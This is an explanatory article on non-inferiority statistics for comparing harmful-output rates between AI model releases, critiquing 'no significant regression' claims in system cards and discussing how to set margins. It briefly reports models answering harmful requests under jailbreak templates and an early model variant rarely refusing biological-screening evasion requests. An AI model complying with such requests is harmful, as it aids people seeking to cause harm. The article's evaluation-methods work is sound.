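# Non-inferiority testing of harmful-output rates between model releases, and the coherence of risk-difference intervals

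## Harmful-output rates, risk differences and confidence intervals

Non-inferiority tests are statistical methods for showing that something new is at most a stated amount worse than something established. They come from medicine, where researchers use them to compare a new drug with an existing one. AI developers have a similar problem when they replace one model with another and want evidence that the new model does not produce harmful outputs much more often. They estimate how often each model produces them by counting harmful outputs in a sample of responses. Chance affects these counts, so a small observed difference may reflect a real difference between the models or only which responses were sampled.

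### Safety evaluations as counts

In a pass-or-fail safety evaluation, the developer assembles a set of prompts, many of them requests the model should decline. The model responds once to each prompt, and a grader, who may be a person or another model, labels each response as harmful or not. The observed harmful-output rate is the share of responses labeled harmful.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, studied Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model that sends each piece of text through four of its many subnetworks. Running only three makes the model faster, and the team tested whether this also made it less safe. They used 472 harmful requests, each inside a template telling the model not to refuse, and graded the responses with Llama Guard 3, a language model for detecting unsafe text. The original model gave harmful responses to 220 requests (46.6%), and the three-subnetwork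 version did so for 307 (65.0%). These are two configurations of one model, but the comparison has the same form as one between two releases.

Rates for commercial models on plainer prompts are often far lower. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of requests that violated the company's usage policy, which is a harmful-output rate of 1.24%.

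A harmful-output rate can be interpreted only together with its prompt set and grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark that the company built around conversations its existing models did not yet handle well, and it states that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI also advises against comparing the card's scores with those in older system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. A developer comparing a release with its predecessor therefore has to run both through the same evaluation.

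### The binomial model and the risk difference

Suppose the developer repeated the evaluation with a fresh sample of prompts of the same kind. The number of harmful responses would almost certainly change a little. The usual way to describe this variation is to assume that each response has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The number of harmful responses X among n prompts then follows a binomial distribution:

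P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n prompts draw a harmful response. The count has an average of np and a standard deviation, its typical distance from that average, of √(np(1 − p)). With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 5%, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7. A count of 40 or 60, which gives an observed rate of 4% or 6%, would therefore be unsurprising.

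A comparison needs two such counts. Hawila and Berg (2021), in *Exact-corrected confidence interval for risk difference in noninferiority binomial trials*, describe the standard version, where each group has its own sample size, probability and independent binomial count. For two models, the probabilities are p_new and p_old. Independence is an idealisation. In *SafeStart*, both configurations answered the same 472 requests, so a request that drew a harmful response from one was more likely to draw one from the other. Shared prompts change how uncertainty is calculated, but not the quantity of interest.

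That quantity is the risk difference, d = p_new − p_old. A positive d means the new model is worse. The observed difference in the Qwen example is +18.4 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 2% is a risk difference of one percentage point, even though the rate has doubled. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports its automated safety results only as such differences, with a change of 0.10 points from Gemini 3.0 Pro on text safety.

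The sign of the difference can be reversed in other work. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, apply non-inferiority tests to model upgrades using scores on which higher is better. If such a score were the share of harmless responses, a two-point fall in it would be a two-point rise in d.

### Where non-inferiority trials came from

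The simplest way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo. But once an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, doctors cannot ethically withhold it from half the patients in a trial. D'Agostino (2011), in *Equivalence and non inferiority trials*, describes how randomised comparisons with a working drug became the norm for this reason. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator, the FDA, notes that people once called these studies clinical equivalence trials. The older name was misleading because a drug that outperforms the existing treatment is non-inferior to it but not equivalent.

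One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Its makers compared it with streptokinase, an older drug known to save lives. To succeed, the trial had to rule out mortality 1.05 percentage points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and reteplase reached the market.

The translation to AI models is fairly direct. Streptokinase corresponds to the predecessor, reteplase to the new release, each patient to a prompt, and a death to a harmful response. The 1.05 points correspond to the margin M, the largest rise in the harmful-output rate that the developer will tolerate. In medicine, the usual reason to tolerate any loss is that the new treatment has some other advantage. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, mentions lower cost and fewer negative effects. A new model might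 likewise be cheaper or more capable.

The analogy with drug trials has limits. The ethical reason for avoiding a placebo doesn't apply to prompts, so the developer compares the release with its predecessor simply because people are using the predecessor now. The developer can also give each prompt to both models, whereas each patient in the reteplase trial received only one of the drugs. Finally, the FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work and expressly makes no recommendation on using these designs to evaluate a drug's safety, so an AI developer who uses the same mathematics to test harmful outputs does so without the regulator's endorsement.

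### Hypotheses and errors

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data provide enough evidence against it. The claim that replaces it is the alternative hypothesis. In the most familiar kind of comparison the null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal. A non-inferiority test has a different one:

- Null hypothesis: d ≥ M. The new model is worse by at least the margin.
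- Alternative hypothesis: d < M. The new model is either no worse or worse by less than the margin.

The developer must fix M before seeing the data. Rejecting the null hypothesis means declaring non-inferiority, so the burden of proof falls on the new model. In Zhang and colleagues' release procedure, the existing model stays in service if the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

The analyst computes a p-value, which for a non-inferiority test is the probability of results at least as favourable to the new model as those observed if the true difference were exactly M, the edge of the tolerated range. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no greater than a level chosen in advance, commonly 5% or 2.5%.

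Suppose a developer gives 1,000 prompts to the old model and another 1,000 to the new one, and the grader finds 50 harmful responses from the old model and 62 from the new one. The observed difference is +1.2 percentage points. Let the margin M be 3 points. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error in it) is about 1.03 points, so the observed difference is 1.8 points, or 1.75 standard errors, below the margin. By the normal approximation, a difference this low or lower would occur about 4% of the time if d were 3 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. At the 5% level the developer can declare the new model non-inferior, even though it produced more harmful responses in the sample.

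A type I error here is declaring non-inferiority when the new model is in fact worse by M or more. This is the dangerous mistake, and the level of the test is meant to cap its probability. Under the condition given by Zhang and colleagues, a p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value of t or less is at most t for every t between 0 and 1. Using such a p-value with a 5% cut-off keeps the probability of a type I error at or below 5%.

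Zhang and colleagues stress that their guarantee describes the procedure over many repetitions and gives no probability for the particular model under test. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean that the new model has a 4% chance of being unacceptably worse. The guarantee also does not mean that at most 5% of the models that pass are bad. If a developer submitted only bad models, every model that passed would be bad.

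The opposite mistake is to miss non-inferiority when it is real. Power is the probability of avoiding this mistake, and it depends on the true difference. With the same design (1,000 prompts per model, a margin of 3 points and a 5% level) and a predecessor with a true rate of 5%, the normal approximation gives a power of about 92% if the new model has the same true rate. If the new model's true rate is 7%, it is still within the margin, but power drops to about 24%. Axelsson notes that researchers often plan non-inferiority trials for 90% power, compared with 80% for ordinary trials, and that they need more participants as the expected difference approaches the margin.

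The non-inferiority test is one-sided because only results on the favourable side of M count against the null hypothesis. In a two-sided test of d = 0, large differences in either direction count against the null, and a test at the 5% level usually allots 2.5% to each direction.

### From tests to intervals

A p-value computed for one margin is little help to a reader who would have preferred another. A confidence interval is more useful because it gives a range of differences compatible with the data. Statisticians often construct one by test inversion, which means testing every possible difference d and keeping those that are not rejected.

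In the example with 50 and 62 harmful responses, the hypothesis that d is 4 points or more has a p-value of 0.003, so the test rejects it at the 5% level. At 3 points the p-value is 0.04, and the test rejects that value too. At 2.8 points it is 0.06, so the test does not reject 2.8 or any smaller value. The upper confidence limit for d is the boundary between the rejected values and the rest, at about 2.9 points.

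The test rejects "d is M or more" for any margin above 2.9 points and fails to reject it for any margin below. The developer can therefore check whether the upper confidence limit is below M instead of computing a p-value.

So far the procedure gives only an upper limit. The lower limit comes from the opposite one-sided test, also at the 5% level, in which the null hypothesis is that d is at or below a given value. This test rules out values below about −0.5 points. The interval from −0.5 to 2.9 points therefore allows 5% error at each end, or 10% in total, which makes it a two-sided 90% interval. Its upper limit matches the one-sided 5% test because that test produced it. For the same reason, a one-sided 2.5% test matches the upper limit of a 95% interval. These matches depend on splitting the error equally between the two ends, which not all published intervals do.

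The "90%" means that if the developer repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true d. About 5% would lie entirely below d, and these can lead to a false declaration of non-inferiority.

Hawila and Berg prove the link between test and limit for one widely used approximate method, with the difference defined with the opposite sign. Their proof assumes that, as the hypothesised difference increases, the test statistic only rises or only falls. This rules out a test that rejects a difference of 3 points, keeps 3.5 and rejects 4. The set of differences that such a test doesn't reject would have a gap, so no single upper limit could reproduce the test's result at every margin.

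*Hypothesis tests*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package ratesci, gives results from a real antibiotic trial that illustrate the rule. The new drug cured 245 of 356 patients and the established one 270 of 370, with a margin of 12.5 points. If we count failures instead of cures, to match the sign of d, the rates are 31.2% and 27.0%. The observed difference is +4.2 points, and a simple normal approximation puts the upper end of the 95% interval at about 10.8, which is below 12.5, so the new antibiotic passes.

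Practice differs on the confidence level. The FDA generally compares the upper end of a 95% interval with the margin, which is a one-sided test at 2.5%. Axelsson reports that the European Medicines Agency has argued that only 95% intervals are acceptable, while the CONSORT guidelines, a widely used standard for reporting trials, leave some room for one-sided tests at 2.5% or 5%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues use 90% intervals to test for equivalence, calling a change equivalent to zero when the whole interval lies between −3 and +3 points. Requiring the upper end to be below +3 points is the same as a one-sided 5% non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

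The choice of interval can decide whether the new model passes. In the example with 1,000 prompts per model and a margin of 3 points, the new model passes with the 90% interval, which ends at 2.9 points, but fails with the 95% interval, which ends at 3.2. Axelsson therefore advises researchers to register both the type of interval and the margin before the trial begins.

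## Why "no significant regression" does not show that a model is no worse

When developers release a model, they often publish a safety report called a system card. Many system cards state that the new model shows no statistically significant regression from its predecessor. This means only that the evaluation did not find strong enough evidence that the new model is worse. It does not show that the new model is about as safe as the old one, because a small evaluation may fail to find such evidence even when the new model is much worse.

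### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules that a developer might use to decide whether a new model may replace the old one. Let d̂ be the observed risk difference, SE its standard error, and z the number of standard errors that the chosen level requires (1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%). The rules are:

- Point estimate: release if d̂ ≤ M.
- No detected harm: release if d̂ − z·SE ≤ M.
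- Non-inferiority: release if d̂ + z·SE ≤ M.

The point-estimate rule uses the observed difference without adjustment. The no-detected-harm rule subtracts an allowance for chance, so it blocks a release only when the data show that the new model is worse by more than M. The non-inferiority rule adds the same allowance, so the new model passes only when the data rule out a rise larger than M.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true difference is 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, so the new model is far outside the tolerated range. The no-detected-harm rule still releases it about 56% of the time, because it blocks only observed differences above 0.2145. The point-estimate rule releases it about 7% of the time. The non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time, because it requires an observed difference of −0.1145 or lower.

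With fewer prompts the standard error is larger, so a given observed difference passes the no-detected-harm rule more easily and the non-inferiority rule less easily. The table below shows how often each rule would pass two new models, using the normal approximation. The predecessor has a true harmful-output rate of 5%, the margin is 3 points and the level is 5%. One new model has a true rate of 10%, which is beyond the margin, and the other has the same rate as the predecessor.

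| Prompts per model | Rule | Passes the worse model (10%) | Passes the unchanged model (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Point estimate | 22% | 92% |
| 200 | No detected harm | 81% | over 99% |
| 200 | Non-inferiority | 0.8% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Point estimate | 4% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | No detected harm | 48% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | Non-inferiority | under 0.1% | 92% |
| 5,000 | Point estimate | under 0.1% | over 99% |
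| 5,000 | No detected harm | 1.5% | over 99% |
| 5,000 | Non-inferiority | under 0.1% | over 99% |

The choice of rule hardly matters for these two models with 5,000 prompts, but it matters a great deal with 200. At that size, the worse model usually passes the no-detected-harm rule, and the unchanged model usually fails the non-inferiority rule. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to run a small evaluation under the no-detected-harm rule and a large one under the non-inferiority rule.

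Published comparisons usually test for any difference, which sets M to zero. This makes the no-detected-harm rule stricter, since a smaller rise is enough to trigger it, but it can still miss a real increase. With 200 prompts per model, a doubling of the true rate from 5% to 10% would produce no significant difference about half the time. In an extreme case, an evaluation uses five prompts per model, and the predecessor gives no harmful responses while the new model gives three. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, takes the total of three as fixed and computes how often chance alone would divide them this unevenly. The probability is one in six, so the increase is not significant at the 5% level.

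Testing against zero can also flag an increase that is smaller than the non-inferiority margin. Suppose two models answer 50,000 prompts each, and the old one gives 500 harmful responses and the new one 600. The rise of 0.2 points is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.33 points. If the margin is 1 point, the new model is still non-inferior.

Zhang and colleagues note that the no-detected-harm rule can control false alarms about safe models, which would help a developer who has time to investigate only a few apparent regressions. But the rule doesn't control the chance of releasing a harmful model.

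### A simulation of the release rules

To measure how the rules behave, Zhang and colleagues simulated releases in which they knew the true difference. They tested the new model on 1, 8 or 32 categories of examples. On each example it scored either 0.2 higher or 0.2 lower than the old model, and the margin was an average loss of 0.02. The harmful version of the new model lost 0.022 on average in one category, just past the margin, and gained 0.08 in all the others. They ran 20,000 trials for each configuration.

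The no-detected-harm rule blocked the new model if at least one category showed significant harm. The exact non-inferiority rule required the model to pass a 5% test in every category, with p-values calculated directly from the binomial distribution. With 512 examples per category, the rules released the harmful model at these rates:

| Rule | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
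| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule did worse with more categories because of a correction against false alarms. Running 32 tests at the 5% level can easily produce a significant result by chance, so the team divided the level by the number of categories. With 32 categories, the rule blocked a release only if harm in at least one category was significant at roughly the 0.16% level. The correction makes the rule less likely to block a safe model, but it also makes a real problem in one category harder to detect. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction, because a harmful model must pass the test in its bad category, and that test already limits its probability of passing to 5%.

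The gap between 99.7% and 2.6% depends heavily on how the team constructed the harmful model. For a single category, a model exactly at the margin passes a no-detected-harm test about 95% of the time and a non-inferiority test about 5% of the time, because of how the tests work. The simulated model was only 0.002 past the margin, so its results had to be close to those figures. The no-detected-harm rule would catch a much worse model more often. The simulation is good evidence of how the rules treat borderline models, but it doesn't estimate how often real developers release harmful ones.

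The team also simulated a safe model that scored 0.01 higher than the old one on average. With one category, this model passed the exact non-inferiority rule in 48% of trials with 128 examples, 96% with 512 and 100% with 2,048. A developer who applies the rule with too little data will therefore reject many acceptable models.

This drawback was even greater in an experiment with real, though very small, neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Candidate replacements had to be non-inferior on each of the ten digits, with a margin of 3 points and only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every candidate failed in all ten runs, including five in which the candidates had been trained further on all ten digits and were on average slightly more accurate than the original network. The test used Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative bound that does not account for how much the scores vary.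 With 36 images, a replacement would have had to beat the old network by about 38 points to pass, which was impossible because the old network was already more than 90% accurate. A less conservative test would have needed fewer images, but the failures are unsurprising with so few per digit.

### How developers word their comparisons

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on nine categories of difficult requests. Each score is the share of responses that do not violate OpenAI's policies, so one minus the score is the harmful-output rate. That rate rose in six of the nine categories, with the largest rises in extremism (from 0% to 7.5%) and hate (from 5.7% to 13.2%). OpenAI attributes the hate result to translation requests that did not really violate its policies.

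OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 performs "on par" with its predecessor and adds: "For most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." The table has no prompt counts or intervals, so a reader can't tell which categories are the exceptions, or how large a regression the data can't rule out in the others.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions it released in ChatGPT in August, is more explicit. It states that GPT-5.6 Sol performs "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to the previous ChatGPT model in all categories except gore and sexual content. This definition treats a failure to find a difference as a finding of similarity. Extremism counts as comparable, although the harmful-output rate in that category rose from 5.7% to 9.4%.

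OpenAI used this kind of wording again in the autumn. In the September GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that the model generally improved on its predecessor at handling harmful requests with images and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant." In an appendix added later that month, OpenAI describes two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as comparable to their predecessors on difficult requests. It dismisses Sol's regression on extremism and Luna's regression on sexual content involving minors as not statistically significant.

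The September card does give 95% intervals for one set of tests, which measure resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. Each interval shows how precisely one model's rate was measured, but doesn't describe the difference between two models.

Anthropic appears to make comparisons in a similar way. *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as comparable to earlier ones in nine of ten risk categories tested over long conversations, though "comparable" may not be Anthropic's word. In the tenth category, suicide and self-harm, the rate of appropriate responses improved from 64% to 94%, which was statistically significant. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives only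 the differences between models, so readers can apply only the point-estimate rule.

### An example with 53 prompts

GPT-5.5's extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925. A statement about significance is not enough to judge this fall without the number of prompts, which OpenAI's table omits.

The August scores suggest that the extremism set contains 53 prompts. Different models scored 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 acceptable responses out of 53, and no other number of prompts below 106 produces all three scores after rounding. This inference assumes that each prompt counted once. Applying it to GPT-5.5 also assumes that OpenAI used the same set in April. GPT-5.5's score of 0.925 fits, but there is some reason to doubt that assumption, because the August scores for hate match a set of 57 prompts and the April ones do not.

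If the number is right, GPT-5.4 Thinking gave 0 harmful responses out of 53 and GPT-5.5 gave 4 out of 53. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12, so the regression is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Both models presumably answered the same prompts, but a test that accounts for this gives almost the same p-value, 0.125.

Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference, which combines separate intervals for the two rates, runs from about −0.6 to +17.9 percentage points. The data are thus compatible with both no change and a rise of almost 18 points. To declare GPT-5.5 non-inferior from this result at the 2.5% level, a developer would have needed a margin of about 18 points, which would be a strange increase to tolerate when the predecessor gave no harmful responses.

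The p-value depends on the number of prompts, which is inferred here because the table does not give it. With 106 prompts, the same scores would mean 0 harmful responses against 8, and the p-value would fall to about 0.007. The regression in extremism would then be significant, and extremism would be one of the exceptions allowed by the phrase "most categories".

The August comparison is slightly more reliable, because all three scores used in the inference come from the same table. On 53 prompts, the previous ChatGPT model gave 3 harmful responses and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 5. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7.3 to +15.2 percentage points. OpenAI describes this result with the word "comparably", but the data are also consistent with the new model being considerably worse.

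The prompt set was also too small to show much in the new model's favour. Even if neither model had given a harmful response to any of the 53 prompts, the upper end of the interval would have been 6.8 points, which is too high to establish non-inferiority with a margin of, say, 3 points.

### Other evidence behind a release

A developer may use evidence beyond the results in a system card to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's August update shows that the company does not require a model to be free of significant regressions, because it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite them. For sexual content, OpenAI cites an additional safeguard outside the model that is meant to stop graphic material from reaching users. It also applies extra restrictions on gore and sexual content for users it believes may be under 18. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell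 significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%, but OpenAI reports that it saw no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments.

OpenAI also estimates how a model will behave in ordinary use. Before a release, it takes past conversations with the predecessor, has the new model write a new final response to each, and labels the results automatically. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes these estimates as mainly a check for worrying regressions and writes that it would investigate a more substantial deterioration further. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 0.056% of responses would potentially violate its harassment policy, compared with 17.8% on the difficult prompts. OpenAI cautions that the method is experimental and sometimes has significant biases, although in earlier research it could predict whether very significant increases would occur.

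Outside testers can also affect a release. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the usual external filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused in the same situation. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

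Finally, people make the decision. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI says an internal report on safeguards informed its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then its leadership's decision. The public card omits some of the report's details, including information that could help attackers.

All this is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI releases models merely because their regressions are insignificant. It does less to justify words like "comparably" and "on par", because readers of the card see those words and not the internal report. Some of the other evidence is also only a report of no worsening. The card says that self-harm responses did not worsen in online experiments, but gives no counts or interval. ChatGPT has so many users that those experiments may have been large enough to rule out any meaningful rise, but a reader would need the upper confidence limit to know.

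## How large a rise in harmful outputs to tolerate

A non-inferiority test offers little protection if its margin is too wide. With a margin of 20 percentage points, a model that gives harmful responses to 15% of prompts could correctly pass the test and replace one that gives almost none. The developer cannot calculate what the margin should be from the evaluation data. Drug regulators have a method for choosing margins that is a useful starting point, although part of it does not apply to AI models.

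### How drug regulators set a margin

A non-inferiority trial of a drug usually has no placebo group, so it cannot show directly that the new drug works. Researchers also rely on earlier trials, which showed how much better the established drug is than a placebo. The FDA calls this whole effect M1. If the new trial shows that the new drug is worse than the established one by less than M1, the new drug must still be better than a placebo.

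Being better than no treatment is a low standard for a drug that will replace one known to save lives, so the FDA usually expects a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of effect that would be clinically acceptable. M2 can never exceed M1.

The 1.05-point margin for reteplase came from this method. Pooled placebo-controlled trials estimated that streptokinase reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% lower limit of 2.1. M1 was set at the lower limit to be cautious. On clinical judgment, a new drug was required to keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points.

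The FDA is strict about M1, because if a trial fails to rule out a loss that large, the new drug may have no effect at all. It is more flexible about M2. If M2 is half of the old drug's effect, a trial that rules out only losses above 52% may still be acceptable. Cardiovascular trials usually set M2 at half of M1, partly because a stricter margin would usually make them too large to run. In antibiotic trials, where the drugs have large effects, margins of 10 to 15 percentage points are common. The FDA generally expects a stricter M2 when treatment failure means an irreversible outcome such as death.

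The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is replacing its 2005 guideline on margins. Its draft replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until the end of May 2026, and the EMA still listed it as a draft in August. Unlike the FDA's guidance, the draft covers trials meant to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount, which is much closer to what an AI developer wants to show. For these comparisons, the EMA asks for a clinical justification of the margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk. It does not accept a fraction of the old drug's effect as a clinical justification on its own, because a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable.

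The FDA and the EMA also disagree about whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows this if, for example, the new drug has fewer serious side effects. The EMA does not let researchers widen the margin for advantages they only expect, and would weigh those advantages after a trial has demonstrated them. The European rule seems better for AI models. Developers expect nearly every new model to be more capable, so a margin that widened with capability would widen at nearly every release. A more capable model may also give more useful help to someone who wants to cause harm.

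### Constancy and assay sensitivity

Calculating M1 relies on the constancy assumption, that the established drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. This was doubtful for streptokinase. Mortality in the placebo groups had been falling, so even if the drug still prevented the same proportion of deaths, it would prevent fewer deaths in absolute terms. A margin taken from the old trials would then be too large.

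For later drugs of this type, the FDA used ratios. Past trials indicated that alteplase reduced mortality to at most 78% of the rate with a placebo. A new drug that kept half of that benefit would reduce it to at most 89%. Mortality with the new drug could therefore be up to 0.89/0.78 = 1.14 times mortality with alteplase. The mortality ratio for the successor drug tenecteplase had an upper limit of 1.104, and the drug reached the market.

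A trial must also be able to detect a difference between the treatments if one exists, a property regulators call assay sensitivity. If patients skip doses or staff record outcomes carelessly, the two drugs will look more alike than they are. This makes an ordinary trial more likely to fail, but it can make a non-inferiority trial succeed when it should not.

Safety evaluations have the same weakness. If a grader misses most harmful responses, both observed rates and the difference between them fall towards zero. Prompts that every model refuses have a similar effect. In both cases the new model may pass because the evaluation could not have detected a problem.

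### What could stand in for the placebo

To copy the regulators' method, an AI developer would need an equivalent of the placebo. The most natural candidate is a version of the predecessor that can follow instructions but has had no safety training. M1 would be the amount by which safety training lowers the harmful-output rate.

The developer can measure this amount directly, which is an advantage over medicine. The EMA considers a trial with the new drug, the old drug and a placebo the best design scientifically, but often hard to justify ethically. A developer faces no comparable obstacle to giving the same prompts to a version without safety training, the predecessor and the new release, and using the same grader for all three. The constancy assumption is then unnecessary, because the calculation uses no results from earlier evaluations. The comparison also checks assay sensitivity. If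 the evaluation barely distinguishes the predecessor from the version without safety training, it is unlikely to detect that a new release has lost some of the training's effect.

The analogy fails when the developer derives a margin from M1, because the margin widens as safety training becomes more effective. Suppose the untrained version gives harmful responses to 60% of prompts and the predecessor to 5%. M1 is then 55 points, and a rule that preserves half of the effect gives a margin of 27.5 points. A new model with a harmful-output rate of 32% would be within that margin. Even a rule that preserves 95% of the effect would allow a rise of 2.75 points, which is more than half of the predecessor's rate.

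This odd result arises because regulators use M1 to avoid approving a drug that does nothing, which is not the problem developers face. A new model can be much safer than an untrained one and still be an unacceptable replacement for its predecessor. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, argued in comments on the FDA's 2010 draft that ruling out M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. This would have removed the need for M2, which the federation considered subjective. An AI developer can't drop M2, because it has to decide how large a loss to tolerate.

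Another possible placebo is no model at all. This comparison is relevant to whether AI helps people do harm that they could not do with a search engine. But without a model there are no outputs, and so no harmful-output rate from which to calculate a margin.

### Absolute, relative and odds-ratio margins

Most of the margins so far have been absolute, meaning they limit the difference p_new − p_old. A relative margin limits the ratio p_new/p_old. An odds-ratio margin limits the ratio of the odds, where the odds of a harmful response are p/(1 − p).

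The choice of margin matters most when harmful outputs are rare. The table below shows three margins applied to predecessors with harmful-output rates of 5% and 0.05%. "Extra" means additional harmful outputs per million responses to the same kind of prompt.

| Margin | Limit from 5% | Extra | Limit from 0.05% | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 1 point | 6% | 10,000 | 1.05% | 10,000 |
| Ratio of 1.2 | 6% | 10,000 | 0.06% | 100 |
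| Odds ratio of 1.2 | 5.94% | 9,400 | 0.06% | 100 |

If the original harmful-output rate is 5%, all three margins allow it to rise by about a fifth. If the original rate is 0.05%, the absolute margin allows an increase of twenty times that rate, while the other two still allow an increase of a fifth.

Relative and odds-ratio margins are almost identical at low rates but differ at high ones. In *SafeStart*, the model Moonlight-16B gave harmful responses to 91.7% of requests when a template dictated the opening words of its answer. A relative margin of 1.2 would allow a rate of 110%, so no model could fail. An odds-ratio margin of 1.2 would allow 93.0%, but few people have an intuition for odds ratios.

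*Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2020) sets out the case for absolute and relative margins. If only the number of bad outcomes matters, a rise from 5% to 10% is as undesirable as one from 45% to 50%, because both mean 50 more per 1,000 patients. This reasoning favours an absolute margin. Many investigators nevertheless consider the first rise more serious, which favours a relative margin. The paper also mentions ISAR-SAFE, a trial in which far fewer patients than expected had bad outcomes. The new treatment easily met its absolute margin, but the data were also consistent with a threefold increase in risk, and the investigators did not conclude that it was non-inferior.

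An AI developer could easily end up in the same position. If a 1-point margin was reasonable when the harmful-output rate was 5%, and later models bring the rate down to 0.05%, the unchanged margin would allow a single release to raise it to 1.05%, 21 times its predecessor's rate. A relative margin avoids this, but it allows a larger increase when the predecessor is worse. For example, a ratio of 1.2 allows a rise of one point from 5% and ten points from 50%.

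### Margins that vary with the baseline rate

Quartagno and colleagues propose that investigators choose a curve, called a non-inferiority frontier, instead of a single margin. The curve gives the highest acceptable rate in the new group for every possible rate in the old one. Fixed absolute and fixed relative margins are both special cases.

Their main example is OVIVA, a trial of whether oral antibiotics were non-inferior to intravenous ones for bone and joint infections. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 5% of patients on the standard therapy and would tolerate 10% on the new one. The observed failure rate, pooled across both groups, was 12.5%. At that rate, the original absolute margin of 5 points would allow 17.5%, and the corresponding ratio of 2 would allow 25%. The investigators judged that 20% would be acceptable, which matches neither figure.

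Quartagno and colleagues recommend a frontier that comes close to this judgment without anyone having to draw it by hand. It holds the following difference constant, where p_max is the highest tolerated rate for the new treatment:

arcsin(√p_max) − arcsin(√p_old)

This arcsine frontier gives a limit of 19.5% for OVIVA. If p̂ is the rate observed in n patients, the variance of arcsin(√p̂) is about 1/(4n) whatever the true rate, so the trial's power changes little if the baseline differs from what the investigators expected.

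An arcsine frontier that allows a rise from 5% to 6% also allows one from 0.05% to about 0.20%. That roughly fourfold increase would mean about 1,460 extra harmful outputs per million responses, compared with 10,000 under the absolute margin and 100 under the relative one. A developer who chose this frontier for its statistical convenience would have to justify the increase separately, because clinicians' opinions about infections are not evidence of what people would accept from a chatbot.

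The main drawback of the arcsine scale is that it is hard to interpret. In the example, the margin on this scale is 0.022, which means nothing to most readers. The investigators can test on the arcsine scale and report an ordinary risk difference, but comparing the reported interval with the margin may then lead to the opposite conclusion from the test. Quartagno and colleagues describe two ways to make the results agree, by adjusting either the reported margin or the confidence level. Testing on the arcsine scale can also require about 40% more patients than testing an absolute margin.

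Alternatively, investigators can observe the baseline rate, take the corresponding absolute margin from the frontier and run an ordinary test of the risk difference. This slightly increases the type I error rate because the same data determine both the margin and the test result, so the team suggests a somewhat stricter significance level. Since the previous model already exists, AI developers can avoid this problem more simply by estimating its rate on a separate sample of prompts and fixing the absolute margin before they test the new model.

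### From a margin to harmful outputs in ordinary use

A margin is easier to judge as a number of harmful outputs. A margin of 3 points allows up to 30,000 extra harmful outputs per million responses, but only if all the prompts resemble those in the evaluation. If a share q of ordinary requests resembles them, and the model is no worse on the rest, the tolerated increase per million responses is:

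extra harmful outputs = q × M × 1,000,000

If one request in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, a margin of 3 percentage points allows up to 30 extra harmful outputs per million responses. For a service that gives a billion responses a day, that is up to 30,000 more harmful outputs a day.

The weak point in this calculation is q, because difficult test prompts may resemble little of what people send. GPT-5.5's harassment rate on OpenAI's difficult prompts was about 320 times OpenAI's estimate for ordinary use.

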